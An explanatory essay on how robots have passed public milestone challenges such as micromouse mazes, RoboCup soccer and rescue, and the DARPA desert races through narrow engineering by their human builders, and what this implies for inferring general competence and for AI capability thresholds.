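# How robots pass public milestone challenges without general competence, and what this means for AI capability thresholds

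## What passing a milestone challenge can and cannot show

A milestone challenge is a publicly announced task whose completion people take as evidence of a broader ability. Robotics has had many since the 1970s, including maze races for small wheeled robots, football matches between robot teams, a desert race for driverless cars in 2005 and a half marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing. Organisers set such tasks to compare machines from different laboratories, and some government bodies, including DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, run competitions hoping to prompt a technical breakthrough. The public tends to take the results as evidence of what robots in general can do.

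Competitions give better evidence than the usual alternative, a video made by the robot's own builders. In his 2006 essay *Robot Competitions*, the roboticist Sven Behnke compared "proof by video" to proof by example, because a robot that works once on film may not work every time, or under slightly less controlled conditions. In a competition, the robot must run outside the laboratory at a set place and time. It is still unclear how much one run shows about other runs, let alone other tasks. Teams have repeatedly passed milestone challenges, within the rules, with machines that could do little else. The problem now extends beyond robotics, because AI developers and lawmakers have begun to tie safety measures to test results.

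### The driving test as an everyday example

In the British driving test, an examiner watches a learner drive for a short time on local roads, and on that evidence the state lets the learner drive anywhere in the country. The test drive is a performance, which is what someone or something did on one occasion under stated conditions. When the state grants the licence, it assumes competence, which is the ability to do a whole range of related tasks, including under conditions one has not prepared for.

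Until October 2010, driving test routes were online, and learners could rehearse the junctions the examiner would use. The Driving Standards Agency then withdrew the routes (*Real driving experience for learners*, 2010). The road safety minister said that learning routes by rote would not teach people to drive "safely and independently" (BBC, *Driving test routes no longer available online*). Learners could also memorise answers for the theory test, which used published questions until January 2012. New questions then replaced them so that candidates could no longer rely on memorised answers, according to the government press release *Better testing for better drivers*. Officials were still adjusting the practical test in 2025, this time to include more high-speed and high-risk roads (*making adjustments to the driving test*, 2025).

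Narrow engineering is design work that raises the chance of passing a particular test without a matching gain in the ability the test is meant to show. Learners who rehearsed a published test route were doing something similar, and they did so within the rules.

### Why people infer competence from one performance

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of iRobot, has warned for more than a decade against inferring competence from performance. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) gave the example of chess programs that ran on ordinary laptops and outranked every human player. They could not explain why one move was better than another except by pointing to the positions that followed, and they could teach people only by playing against them.

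Brooks (2017) made the argument more fully two years later, in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI. He argued that people learn to estimate how well a person will do one thing from how well they did another, and that this usually works. A traveller who gets confident, sensible directions from a stranger goes on to ask how to pay on the local buses. A customer sent to the wrong aisle by a shop assistant does not ask that assistant a second question. People make a mistake when they hear that a robot has performed some task and assume it has the general competence that a person performing the same task would have.

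*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why the inference works for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also help them do many other things. A chess program, however, plays well because its programmers did the learning and built the results into it.

Brooks made the argument again in April 2026, after a humanoid robot ran the Beijing half marathon in less time than the human world record. He said in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that one such performance fools people into crediting the machine with "the same general competence as a human". A human runner's finish can tell us something about the runner's balance, perception and resilience. Brooks had made the same argument that January about dancing and somersaulting humanoids. In *Predictions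 Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he called these displays "humanoid robot theater" because the builders had used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to perfect each movement for the exact floors and walls in the video. A four-year-old, by contrast, can walk into an unfamiliar house, climb its stairs and open doors with unfamiliar handles.

Some of Brooks's evidence is out of date. In 2017 he noted that software which correctly labelled a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Current AI models answer such questions easily. How broad an ability lies behind a performance therefore has to be checked for each kind of machine, and the answer can change within a few years. Brooks also has a stake, since he runs a robotics company and marks his own forecasts. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*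 (2026) has a separate category for events that look like a predicted milestone but are a different achievement underneath. Brooks puts Waymo's driverless taxis in this category because remote staff can send commands to a car in difficulty. A passenger who has crossed San Francisco with nobody at the wheel might mark that forecast differently, and Brooks accepts that customers may be happy with what they got.

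### The inference as a formula

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts the inference in exact form:

posterior odds of competence = prior odds × P(pass | competent) / P(pass | not competent)

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the system is competent, and the posterior odds are those odds after it has passed. P(pass | competent) is the probability that a competent system passes. P(pass | not competent) is the probability that a system passes if it lacks the competence the test was meant to show. Such a pass is called a false pass. A false fail occurs when a competent system does not pass.

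Suppose one system in ten is competent, so the prior odds of competence are 1 to 9. If 90% of competent systems and 5% of incompetent ones pass the challenge, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The posterior odds are then 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, so a pass raises the probability of competence from 10% to 67%. Now suppose the teams spend a year engineering for this one test, which raises the share of incompetent systems that pass from 5% to 50%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.8 and the posterior odds to 1.8 to 9, so a pass raises the probability of competence from 10% to only 17%.

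Counting systems gives the same result. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are competent and 90 of those pass. Among the other 900, 45 pass in the first case and 450 in the second. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that a pass is weaker evidence of competence when more incompetent systems pass. The two cases differ in what the builders did beforehand, but spectators see only the same robot crossing the same line.

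The formula also accounts for Brooks's traveller. Very few people can give clear directions in a language they do not speak, so the false-pass rate is close to zero and one good answer is strong evidence that the person giving it speaks the language.

A second pass on the same course mostly confirms that the machine is reliable there, because engineering fitted to a course will usually work on that course again. It therefore raises the probability less than an independent run would. If the two runs were independent, the ratio would apply twice, and even at 1.8 the second pass would raise the probability to 26%.

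Open contests are also hard to interpret because news reports tend to describe the best of many entrants as what "robots" can now do. If 20 teams enter, none with a competent machine, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### How preparation weakens a test

The jump from 5% to 50% in the example is a case of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Developers compare AI models on standard tests called benchmarks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains that a benchmark score is informative only while it stays correlated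 with the ability behind it, and that once developers optimise for the score, it increasingly measures their optimisation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen.

Teams have an incentive to specialize as soon as a milestone challenge is announced. They know the task, the date and often the prize, and spending money on that task improves their chance of winning more than spending it on general ability. The psychologist Donald Campbell described the same effect in schools in 1976. He wrote that achievement tests may be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal of teaching.

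Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a good test under pressure, but some tests are poor from the start. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it claims to measure. The "construct" is something that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or driving ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe the parts of construct validity in *Measuring what Matters*. Face validity means that the test looks right at first sight. Content validity means that its tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, and predictive validity means that its results forecast later performance. The results should also agree with those of other tests of the same ability and not with those of tests of different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces these last two requirements to a 1955 psychology paper.

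Public robot challenges tend to do best on face validity, since organisers choose tasks that will impress an audience. A humanoid running a road race looks athletic to anyone, though the race may involve no doors, crowds or unfamiliar ground. If a challenge is held once, with no second test of the same ability, nobody can check whether the results agree.

Tests built for people can lose their validity when machines take them. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Evidence of validity is often missing even for language model benchmarks, though rerunning one costs far less than rerunning a desert race. When 29 experts reviewed 445 of these benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles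 presented any evidence of construct validity and that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's 2019 paper explains what narrow engineering consists of. It separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and uses the word "intelligence" only for the efficiency. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent under this definition. Skill alone does not show how intelligent a system is, because developers can raise skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into the system or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

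Chollet uses a lookup table to show how a system can be skilled without being generally capable. The table stores many situations from a video game, each with a suitable action. When a new situation arises, the program finds the nearest stored one and copies its action. With enough entries, such a program could master any game for which its builders can generate unlimited examples, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything else. Chollet therefore proposes to judge a system by how it handles situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. For robot competitions, the requirement about the developer matters most, because an engineer who has walked the course can build what they learned into the robot.

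The distinction is hard to measure. Chollet's own test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC, requires the solver to work out a new rule from a few examples. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a measure tied so closely to one kind of puzzle risks capturing aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. ARC results do at least show that similar scores can conceal large differences between systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the test, found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. That comparison uses cost, which only roughly indicates how much practice a system needed.

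### False passes, false fails and real achievements

A false pass does not require cheating, though cheating is the most obvious route to one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the example of a student who succeeds without competence by cheating in an examination. But the learner driver who memorised the published route did nothing wrong, and neither does a team that builds a robot for the announced course. The rules of a challenge determine who wins, and a judge who finds no breach of them has not shown that the winning robot has a broader ability.

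OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players in open matches. The company called it a step towards systems that could handle the complexity and uncertainty of the real world. As Chollet recounts, the program played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. Its victories over the professionals were genuine, but once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

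According to *Just aware enough* (2026), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". This definition excludes a single lucky run. It also requires that success not be a coincidence, which excludes memorised answers and gaming the test.

The same definition allows for false fails, in which a competent system fails because the conditions are inappropriate. A knowledgeable student may fail from anxiety, and a capable robot may lose a race because of a loose cable. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that a language model may be unable to reply in the format required by a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant competence. False fails lower P(pass | competent) in the formula, which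 makes failure weak evidence too. If competent systems passed only 30% of the time and incompetent ones 5%, a fail would lower the probability of competence from 10% to about 8%. Psychologists who study people guard against both errors, but researchers who study language models have looked almost exclusively for false passes, according to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*.

A narrow pass can also be a considerable technical achievement. An engineer told Scientific American that the Beijing runners depended on real progress in keeping motors cool over a long distance. Some buyers also don't need a system with broad abilities. Chollet holds that skill at a task is the right thing to measure if, and only if, the task as specified is the end goal. The photo-labelling software of 2017 met that condition for search engines because, as Brooks noted, they could show several pictures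 and let the user pick the right one.

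## Simple tricks and special hardware: maze-running mice and robot soccer

In May 1977 Donald Christiansen, editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, challenged his readers to build a "micromouse", a small self-contained robot that could find its way through a maze. He wanted robots that learned, so the magazine would keep the layout secret until race time, and each mouse would learn from its mistakes in test runs and go faster in the final run, as Christiansen (2014) recalled in *The amazing micromouse roars on*. Under the rules Robinson (1978) described in *Microcomputers*, each mouse had three passes through the maze, and the fastest would win $1,000.

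The contest received more than 6,000 entries, but only 15 mice competed in the final in New York in June 1979, and six of them solved the maze. IEEE Spectrum's own report, *The amazing micromice* (1979), explains that the challenge was to build a "thinking mouse", but a loophole in the rules let unintelligent mice enter too, and one of the simpler mice won.

### How a wall follower won in 1979

Moonlight Flash followed the right-hand wall to the exit without a map of the maze, taking 30.04 seconds on its first run, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The battle of the wall huggers* (1979). Its builders, Art Boland, Ron Dilbeck and Phil Stover, had also entered two much cleverer mice, Moonlight Special and Moonlight Express, which explored the maze on their first run, stored its junctions and took the shortest route on their second and third. The team built Flash only after a trial in Los Angeles,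 where Harvey Wallbanger, a wall follower from Hewlett-Packard with "no electronic intelligence", got through in 41 seconds.

Accounts of the result conflict. A week after the final, New Scientist's *Mighty mouse robot Derby* (1979) reported that Moonlight Express had won and that the wall follower was ineligible for the prize. IEEE Spectrum is the better source because it ran the contest and published Flash's time for each run. Two later histories, by Birmingham City University and the British micromouse society UKMARS, also name a wall follower as the winner.

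The shortest route through the maze was 8 metres long, while following the right-hand wall took a mouse 15.83 metres. Flash covered the longer route at an average of 53 centimetres a second. New Scientist reported that Express needed 100 seconds for its first run and just over 30 for its third, which works out to about 27 centimetres a second over the short route. Express's map cut the distance by about half, but Flash made up for having no map by going about twice as fast. Flash's builders were also lucky, because the left-hand wall led along 30.05 metres. IEEE Spectrum described the advantage to right-hand followers as arbitrary. A left-hand follower with Flash's average speed would have taken 57 seconds.

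A wall follower even won the runner-up prize for the smartest mouse. The Canadian builders of Mushka had planned a microprocessor and a learning program, but they ran out of time and fitted a few logic gates instead. According to Roger Allan's report in the magazine, the gates worked two switches and two motors so that the mouse bumped its way along the right-hand wall. Cattywampus, which recorded its path and worked out the shortest way to unexplored passages, never finished. Its builders had poor control over its speed, so it sped down the opening straight, hit a wall and stuck there. This was a false fail, on the same afternoon that wall followers earned false passes.

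### Why following a wall works, and where it fails

A right-hand wall follower turns right wherever it can, otherwise goes straight if it can, and turns left or back only when it has no other choice. If the entrance and exit are both gaps in the outer wall, this method leads to the exit whenever a route exists. The two gaps cut the outer wall into two pieces, and any inner wall attached to a piece forms part of it. The mouse enters with one piece on its right and follows its outline in and out of every dead end. Because the outline has a finite length and ends at the exit, the mouse must get there. Inner walls that stand apart from both pieces make no difference, because the mouse never follows them. If inner walls join the two pieces together, they block every route to the exit.

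The guarantee disappears when the goal is in the middle. In this small maze, M is the start, with the mouse facing up the page, and G is the goal, which is open only on its right:

```
+---+---+---+
|           |
+   +---+   +
|   | G     |
+   +---+   +
| M         |
+---+---+---+
```

With up as north, the mouse starts in the south-west cell. A right-hand follower goes east along the bottom and then north up the right side. On its third move it reaches the east cell, where the goal is open on its left, but it drives past because it is following the wall on its right. After eight moves it is back at the start, and without a memory it will repeat the lap forever. A left-hand follower makes the same lap in the other direction. Either mouse would get out within one lap if the outer wall had an exit, but neither can reach G, because the walls around G do not touch the outer wall.

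A mouse can solve this maze if it keeps a map. The usual method is flood fill, which IEEE at UCI's *Floodfill*, a guide from a group at the University of California, Irvine, calls the most popular algorithm in the contest. The mouse gives every cell a number, its distance from the goal:

d(goal) = 0, and for every other cell, d(cell) = 1 + the smallest d among the neighbours that no known wall blocks

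At first the mouse assumes the maze has no inner walls. It moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest number, records any walls it finds there, recalculates the numbers and moves again. *Quantitative Comparison of Flood Fill and Modified Flood Fill Algorithms* (George Law, 2013) compares this to water running downhill. If the mouse goes straight ahead whenever two neighbouring cells are equally good, the numbers for the small maze change as follows.

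| | NW | N | NE | W | Goal | E | SW (start) | S | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| After the first run | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| After the second run | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

On the first run, the mouse drives north to the west cell and finds a wall between it and the goal. It continues around the top, finds another wall at the north cell, and enters the goal from the east after six moves. It hasn't visited the south cell, so its map still shows an opening to the goal from there. On the second run, it tries that way, finds a wall, and continues to the east cell, reaching the goal by the shortest possible route, in four moves. The mouse has learned from its earlier run, as Christiansen had asked.

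Unlike a wall follower, a mouse using flood fill needs memory and a fair amount of arithmetic. In Law's simulation of a 2012 competition maze, a mouse that recalculated every cell at each step made 135,936 updates before it found its best run. A modified version that updated only the affected cells made 3,197. The mouse must also always know which cell it is in and which way it is facing, or it will put walls in the wrong places on its map.

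### Moving the goal instead of banning the trick

John Billingsley of Portsmouth Polytechnic organised the first European contest, held in London in 1980. He had read that a fast wall follower was beating cleverer mice in America and that people were trying to outlaw it. Billingsley (1985), in *Alternative robotics*, asked whether a ban "was really playing the game" and concluded that the rules were at fault. So he put the target at the centre of the maze and surrounded it with closed routes. He also told entrants the maze's size, 16 squares by 16, and the target's location, so that they could concentrate on control, navigation, mapping and strategy.

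A ban on wall followers would have been hard to apply, because judges would have had to decide how much extra capability turned a wall follower into a thinking mouse. Moonlight Flash, for example, had a microprocessor and memory, and its builders had designed it to detect and avoid dead ends, though they ran out of time to include this in the final. Once the goal had moved, judges could time the runs without assessing the designs.

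The change removed the easiest false pass, but it did not immediately make the contest a good test of maze-solving programs. *On Micromice and the First European Micromouse Competition* (Caplinger, 1980) reports that nine mice came to London and only one reached the centre, after some human handling. A precisely engineered Swiss mouse went wrong at a taped seam in the floor. When handlers picked up a mouse in trouble and turned it to face the right way, its map no longer matched the maze, and it was permanently lost. One builder told New Scientist that anybody could write a maze-solving algorithm in a day, and a member of the Finnish team said that steering was the biggest problem. Failure in 1980 was therefore weak evidence that a mouse had a bad program. According to UKMARS, eight of 13 mice reached the centre in Paris a year later, and by 1984 the winner covered a 70-square route in 27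 seconds.

Billingsley's fix has lasted, and IEEE's *MicroMouse Rules 2020* still require a destination that a mouse cannot find by following a wall. The British organisers also created a separate contest for wall followers. Under UK Micromouse's 2009 rules, the left-hand wall in this contest does lead to the centre. The rules describe the contest as simpler than the main one, which makes it clear that a win there shows less ability.

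The mapping test has also become easier to prepare for. The Irvine guide sets out flood fill in about a dozen lines, and students at the University of Notre Dame used the same method for a mouse in 2026. A mouse that reaches the centre today shows that its builders can implement a well-known mapping method in a reliable machine. The builders also know the size of the grid and the position of the goal in advance, which is much more information than a robot would have about a stranger's house.

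### Special hardware in robot soccer and rescue

Robot soccer teams used hardware as a shortcut. RoboCup, an international contest first held in 1997, aims to produce a team of humanoid robots that can beat the best human football team by 2050. One of its leagues, the small-size league, is for little wheeled robots. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011) argued in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* that performance in this league depended much more on fast drives and specialised devices than on intelligent play.

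They singled out two devices, the chip-kicker and the dribble bar. A chip-kicker lets a robot shoot the ball at great speed from anywhere on the field. A dribble bar brushes the ball from above so that it moves with the robot in any direction, much as if the robot had picked it up. The robot therefore needs much less balance and timing than a person would to keep the ball through a turn. Human footballers have no equivalent of either device, and both are easier to develop than good AI.

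Some teams had tailored their robots very closely to the written rules. At RoboCup 1999, one of the three authors had to repaint the centre lines at two in the morning because a team had shown that they were 2 millimetres wider than the rules specified and claimed that its vision system could not compensate.

RoboCup also has a rescue contest, in which robots search rough, unmapped arenas for simulated victims. In 2005 a team could multiply its score by detecting the same victim with several kinds of sensor. A human operator could spot a victim through the robot's camera, then use the heat, motion and carbon dioxide sensors to report the same victim again, earning more points without finding anyone else. Organisers later replaced the flat floor of the simplest arena with angled panels, and Anderson and colleagues complained that this encouraged teams to deal with one precise type of floor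 instead of uneven ground in general. The rescue course also had harder areas, but teams could avoid them.

### How entrants kept their designs useful

Teams in these contests had a large say in the rules. Anderson and colleagues thought this was why narrow designs survived, since a team that has invested heavily in a specialised solution wants to keep using it. They predicted that RoboCup would probably never remove dribble bars and chip-kickers. In the rescue contest, most teams relied at least partly on teleoperation, or remote control by a person. Rule changes tended not to encourage autonomy, because it gave the existing teams no advantage. Billingsley had an easier position in 1980, when the European contest was new and had no established teams with designs to protect.

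It is hard to say how strong this influence was. Anderson and colleagues give examples but no record of which rule changes teams proposed or blocked, and they helped run HuroCup, a separate contest that makes each humanoid robot compete in a range of events. They also acknowledge that RoboCup made its games harder over the years, for example by removing the walls that kept robots on the field and the markers that helped them work out their position, so teams evidently did not stop every change. Organisers also had their own reason to keep the kickers, because fast games attract the public and help pay for an expensive event.

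Peter Stone, a computer scientist who had won RoboCup events and helped organise them, was more optimistic. Stone (2003), in *Multiagent Competitions and Research*, accepted that the first contest in a series will probably go to whoever has the best solution for that particular game. But other teams copy that solution, and later contests depend on more general abilities. In 1997 the winners in the simulation and small-robot leagues had the best low-level sensing and movement, and by 1998 several teams had similar capabilities. This is a good argument about who wins, but it helps less with what a spectator can infer from a match. Once every team has a dribble bar, the bar no longer decides the result, but it still produces much of the ball control that the spectator sees.

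Stone also favoured a general rule against anything outside the spirit of the competition. The simulation league had used such a rule from its first year. The small-robot league preferred precise, complete rules, which he thought encouraged teams to exploit minor details. He admitted that a general rule could lead to heated arguments. It would also have required judges to decide whether Moonlight Flash was within the spirit of the competition, the kind of decision Billingsley avoided by moving the goal.

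### When clever hardware is a fair answer

The builders of these machines can reply that good hardware is part of good robotics, since a robot is a physical object. Moonlight Flash had optical sensors on long arms, which let it round corners without touching the wall or slowing down. Boland said his team did not try to add learning to any of its mice until they moved accurately and repeatably. At the first trial in 1978, four of the six mice failed because they could not get round a right-angled corner after bumping into its walls. James Hamblen's mouse got round because it was cylindrical and could always turn.

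A round body would help in any maze with tight corners, wherever the goal was, but following the outer wall helps only if that wall leads to the goal. The engineering defence is therefore much stronger for the parts of a design that would still be useful if the organisers changed the course. It applies to a carbon dioxide sensor, which might find a buried person whom a camera would miss, but not to the 2005 scoring, which gave teams points for aiming that sensor at someone they had already found.

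Contests also have purposes besides measurement, and a wall follower or a dribble bar does little harm to those described here. IEEE Spectrum wanted publicity for engineering as well as a technical challenge, and its contest appeared on the evening television news. Billingsley valued his contest because it taught large numbers of young engineers to make control theory work in practice. He also noticed that the audience at a trial in Portsmouth enjoyed the mice's disasters more than their successes. A dean at UC San Diego praised micromouse for making students work on an entire robotics system, from the hardware to the high-level code.

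They answer the criticism as long as nobody also uses the result as a measurement. Stone had been on several winning teams, but he did not offer the wins as proof that any particular technique worked, since two teams differ in too many ways for one result to show that. He ran controlled experiments instead. Christiansen could not use the same defence so easily, because he had asked for mice that learned from their mistakes, and the grand prize went to one whose time barely improved, from 30.04 seconds on its first attempt to 29.78 on its third.

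## Planning done by people before the start: the desert races of 2004 and 2005

The DARPA Grand Challenge was a race across the Mojave Desert for vehicles with no driver and no remote control. DARPA ran it in March 2004, when no vehicle finished, and again in October 2005, when five did. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that by 2002, more than a decade of military research had produced only a few slow, clumsy driverless vehicles. DARPA hoped a public prize would bring more engineers to the problem.

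DARPA's *Rules* for the 2004 race described future combat vehicles that would cross varied terrain without road signs or "pre-programmed routes". But teams in the race received a route as a computer file two hours before the start. This allowed preplanning, which is planning that people or software do before a run, using information given in advance. In 2005, one team had 13 people edit the route by hand.

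### The rules and the failure of 2004

The prize in 2004 was $1 million for the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours. Each vehicle had to carry all its computers, and after the start no team member could touch it or send it a signal. It could receive GPS signals for finding its position and a stop command from the DARPA staff who followed it.

DARPA tried to exclude crude solutions in advance, such as a huge vehicle that drove in a straight line and crushed whatever was in its way. The chief judge could also change the rules to shut out any approach that might win without the technical achievement DARPA wanted, a power similar to the general rule Stone favoured for robot soccer. DARPA did not use this power against preplanning. The rules prohibited surveying the route only in the last two hours before the start. The route was secret until then, but a team could spend months driving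 the desert roads that the route might follow.

The 2004 course ran 142 miles from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. *Stanley* (2006), the paper by Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues on the car that won the 2005 race, reports that 107 teams registered, 15 qualified, and no vehicle completed more than about 5% of the course. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* describes the failures. One vehicle's brakes locked at the start, and another ran into the bushes at speed and rolled over on its way back to the road. TerraMax, a 5-ton military truck, stopped after 1.2 miles because sensor data overwhelmed its operating system. The Golem Group's pickup truck stalled on a hill after 5.2 miles because the team had set the accelerator to go no more than halfway down, so its failure was weak evidence about how well it could find a road.

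Sandstorm, a converted military Humvee built by Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, went furthest, at 7.4 miles. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues report in *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (2004) that it hit three fence posts and a boulder before it got stuck on a hairpin bend. Fourteen people had edited its route that morning, but their careful planning could not make up for the robot's failure to avoid obstacles.

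DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, said it had not mattered whether anyone finished, because the agency wanted to spark interest in the field. According to DARPA (2014), the agency announced another race the next day. It also doubled the prize.

### Which parts of driving the route file removed

On the morning of the 2005 race, DARPA gave each team a CD with a list of 2,935 waypoints that, joined in order, traced the whole course. Each waypoint had a latitude and longitude, the width of the corridor the vehicle had to stay in, and a speed limit. The waypoints were 237 feet (72 metres) apart on average, and closer together in bends. The corridor was between 3 and 30 metres wide and generally matched the width of the road. The speed limits ranged from 5 to 50 miles per hour.

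Because this file set the route, no robot had to choose between two roads or find its way back after a wrong turn. Thrun and colleagues write that "no global path planning was required", so the race tested whether robots could find the road and avoid obstacles at high speed. The file also determined much of how fast to drive. Stanford's car, Stanley, drove 68.2% of the course at speeds its software had calculated before the start from DARPA's speed limits and the sharpness of the bends. It drove the other 31.8% more slowly because of what its sensors measured.

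DARPA also simplified the driving. When a faster vehicle caught up with a slower one, officials paused the slower one so that the other could pass it while it was stationary. They had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could cover the whole course, so nobody needed an exotic vehicle.

Some of this planning had good reasons. The speed limits protected the desert, nearby infrastructure and the DARPA staff who drove behind each robot. A route file may also be realistic for some military work. Tether was interested in convoys in which a human driver at the front would send coordinates to the robots behind. Those robots would need much the same abilities as the racers. But finishing the race could not show that a vehicle would manage without a route file, which was the ability DARPA had described in its rules.

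### How the Red Team edited its routes

The Red Team first tried to prepare for the 2004 race by making a "perfect map" of the roughly 50,000 square miles around the likely course. Its members spent about 1,000 hours correcting the map's roads and still did not trust it completely, so they decided to wait for DARPA's file and correct only the narrow strip of desert it covered.

The software that drew the first version of the 2004 route depended heavily on where team members had already been. It gave every square metre a score based on the time needed to cross it, then looked for the path with the lowest total. Open ground that a team member had driven over with a GPS recorder scored lower than a highway that nobody from the team had tried.

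For 2005 the team entered two vehicles, Sandstorm and H1ghlander, and prepared more thoroughly. It drove nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance in the Mojave and scanned the roads with lasers. It combined the scans with elevation models and detailed satellite and aerial photographs in a 1.8-terabyte database. On race morning a staff of 21 waited for the CD in a mobile office near the start. Thirteen would edit the route, three would set speeds, and the other five were three managers, a statistician and a strategist.

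When the course arrived, software laid it over the database, turned every corner into a curve and calculated a safe speed for each one. It then lowered the highest speeds to limits based on months of desert trials. Managers gave each editor a segment of the route. The editors used photographs, maps and laser scans to adjust the path so that it took tight turns as a racing driver would and kept away from cliff edges. They marked stretches near gates, washouts and underpasses "slow", and paved roads and dry lake beds "warp speed". The managers kept reassigning segments until at least four people had reviewed each part of the route. Finally, the team leader, William "Red" Whittaker, decided that H1ghlander should finish in 6.3 hours and Sandstorm in 7.0, and software adjusted the speeds to match.

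*Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* (Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues, 2005) explains that the team did this because good human drivers read the terrain and slow down for rough ground, but robots did not yet do so "without the benefit of preplanning". The editors therefore supplied some of the judgement that a spectator might have credited to the robots. Much of this was narrow engineering. Laser scans of Mojave roads would not help a robot in another desert, although the method of replacing corners with curves would.

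### How Stanley used the file and found the road

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with sensors on its roof and six computers in its boot. The Stanford team's software prepared the entire route in about 20 seconds on a laptop, and nobody edited the result. The software added points in the bends, moved the points to smooth the line while keeping it inside DARPA's corridor, and fitted a curve through them.

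The software then gave each point a maximum speed, low enough to respect DARPA's limit, take the bend safely and leave room to brake for whatever came next. In bends, the team limited sideways acceleration to 0.75 metres per second squared. This acceleration equals the speed squared divided by the radius of the bend, so:

maximum speed in a bend = √(0.75 × radius)

In a bend with a radius of 50 metres, this comes to 6.1 metres per second, or about 14 miles per hour. The team kept the limit low so that Stanley could still swerve around an obstacle halfway through the bend.

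During the race, this line was only a reference. Ten times a second, the software compared possible paths to the left and right of it and chose one that avoided obstacles and stayed in the corridor. The basic rule for following the chosen path was:

steering angle = ψ + arctan(k × x / u)

Here ψ is the angle between the car's heading and the path, x is the distance of the front wheels from the path, u is the speed, and k is a constant for how strongly the car corrects its position. With k set to 1 per second, a car half a metre off the path at 10 metres per second would turn its wheels about 3 degrees further towards the path. At 20 metres per second it would turn them half as far, because the same steering movement has more effect at speed.

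Stanley detected obstacles with five lasers that scanned the ground up to about 22 metres ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and could mark a square as an obstacle if two nearby measurements differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres. This rule gave too many false alarms, marking 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles in the team's data. An error of less than half a degree in the software's estimate of the car's tilt could make a flat road appear to have a step in it.

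The team noticed that these errors grew with the time between the two measurements, so it had the software calculate the probability that a height difference was real, with less confidence in measurements taken further apart in time. The team tuned this calculation using examples of drivable terrain, which it collected by having a person drive the car only over clear ground. On separate test data, the false alarms fell to 0.002%.

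The lasers had enough range for Stanley to drive at 25 miles per hour, but the team estimated from the 2004 course that it would need to reach 35. A camera could often cover the road 70 metres ahead, but the team could not know in advance what colour the road would be. The software therefore stored the camera's colours for ground that the lasers had just found to be clear, and classified more distant ground of similar colour as road too. It updated these colours as the car moved, and in a qualifying run it adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second. The team used the camera only to control speed. If it showed no clear road for the next 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles per hour and relied on the lasers.

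Stanley handled road surfaces that its builders had not seen, which is closer to what Chollet wanted from a test than following an edited route. Other parts of the design suited desert roads in particular. The software steered towards the middle of the road because rocks, brush and fence posts are mostly at the sides, and it assumed the road's edges ran roughly parallel to DARPA's line.

### What an 11-minute win can show

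Five of the 23 vehicles that started in 2005 completed the 132 miles. The table compares their times, taken from the Wikipedia article *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*, with Whittaker's orders.

| Vehicle | Team | Ordered time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | Stanford | – | 6 h 54 min |
| Sandstorm | Red Team | 7 h 0 min | 7 h 5 min |
| H1ghlander | Red Team | 6 h 18 min | 7 h 14 min |
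| Kat-5 | Gray Team | – | 7 h 30 min |
| TerraMax | Oshkosh Truck | – | 12 h 51 min |

TerraMax exceeded the ten-hour limit, which is probably why Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007) counts only four finishers. Sandstorm missed its planned time by five minutes and H1ghlander by 56. If H1ghlander had kept to its plan, it would have beaten Stanley by 36 minutes. H1ghlander's engine lost power during the race, which its route editors could not have foreseen from a map.

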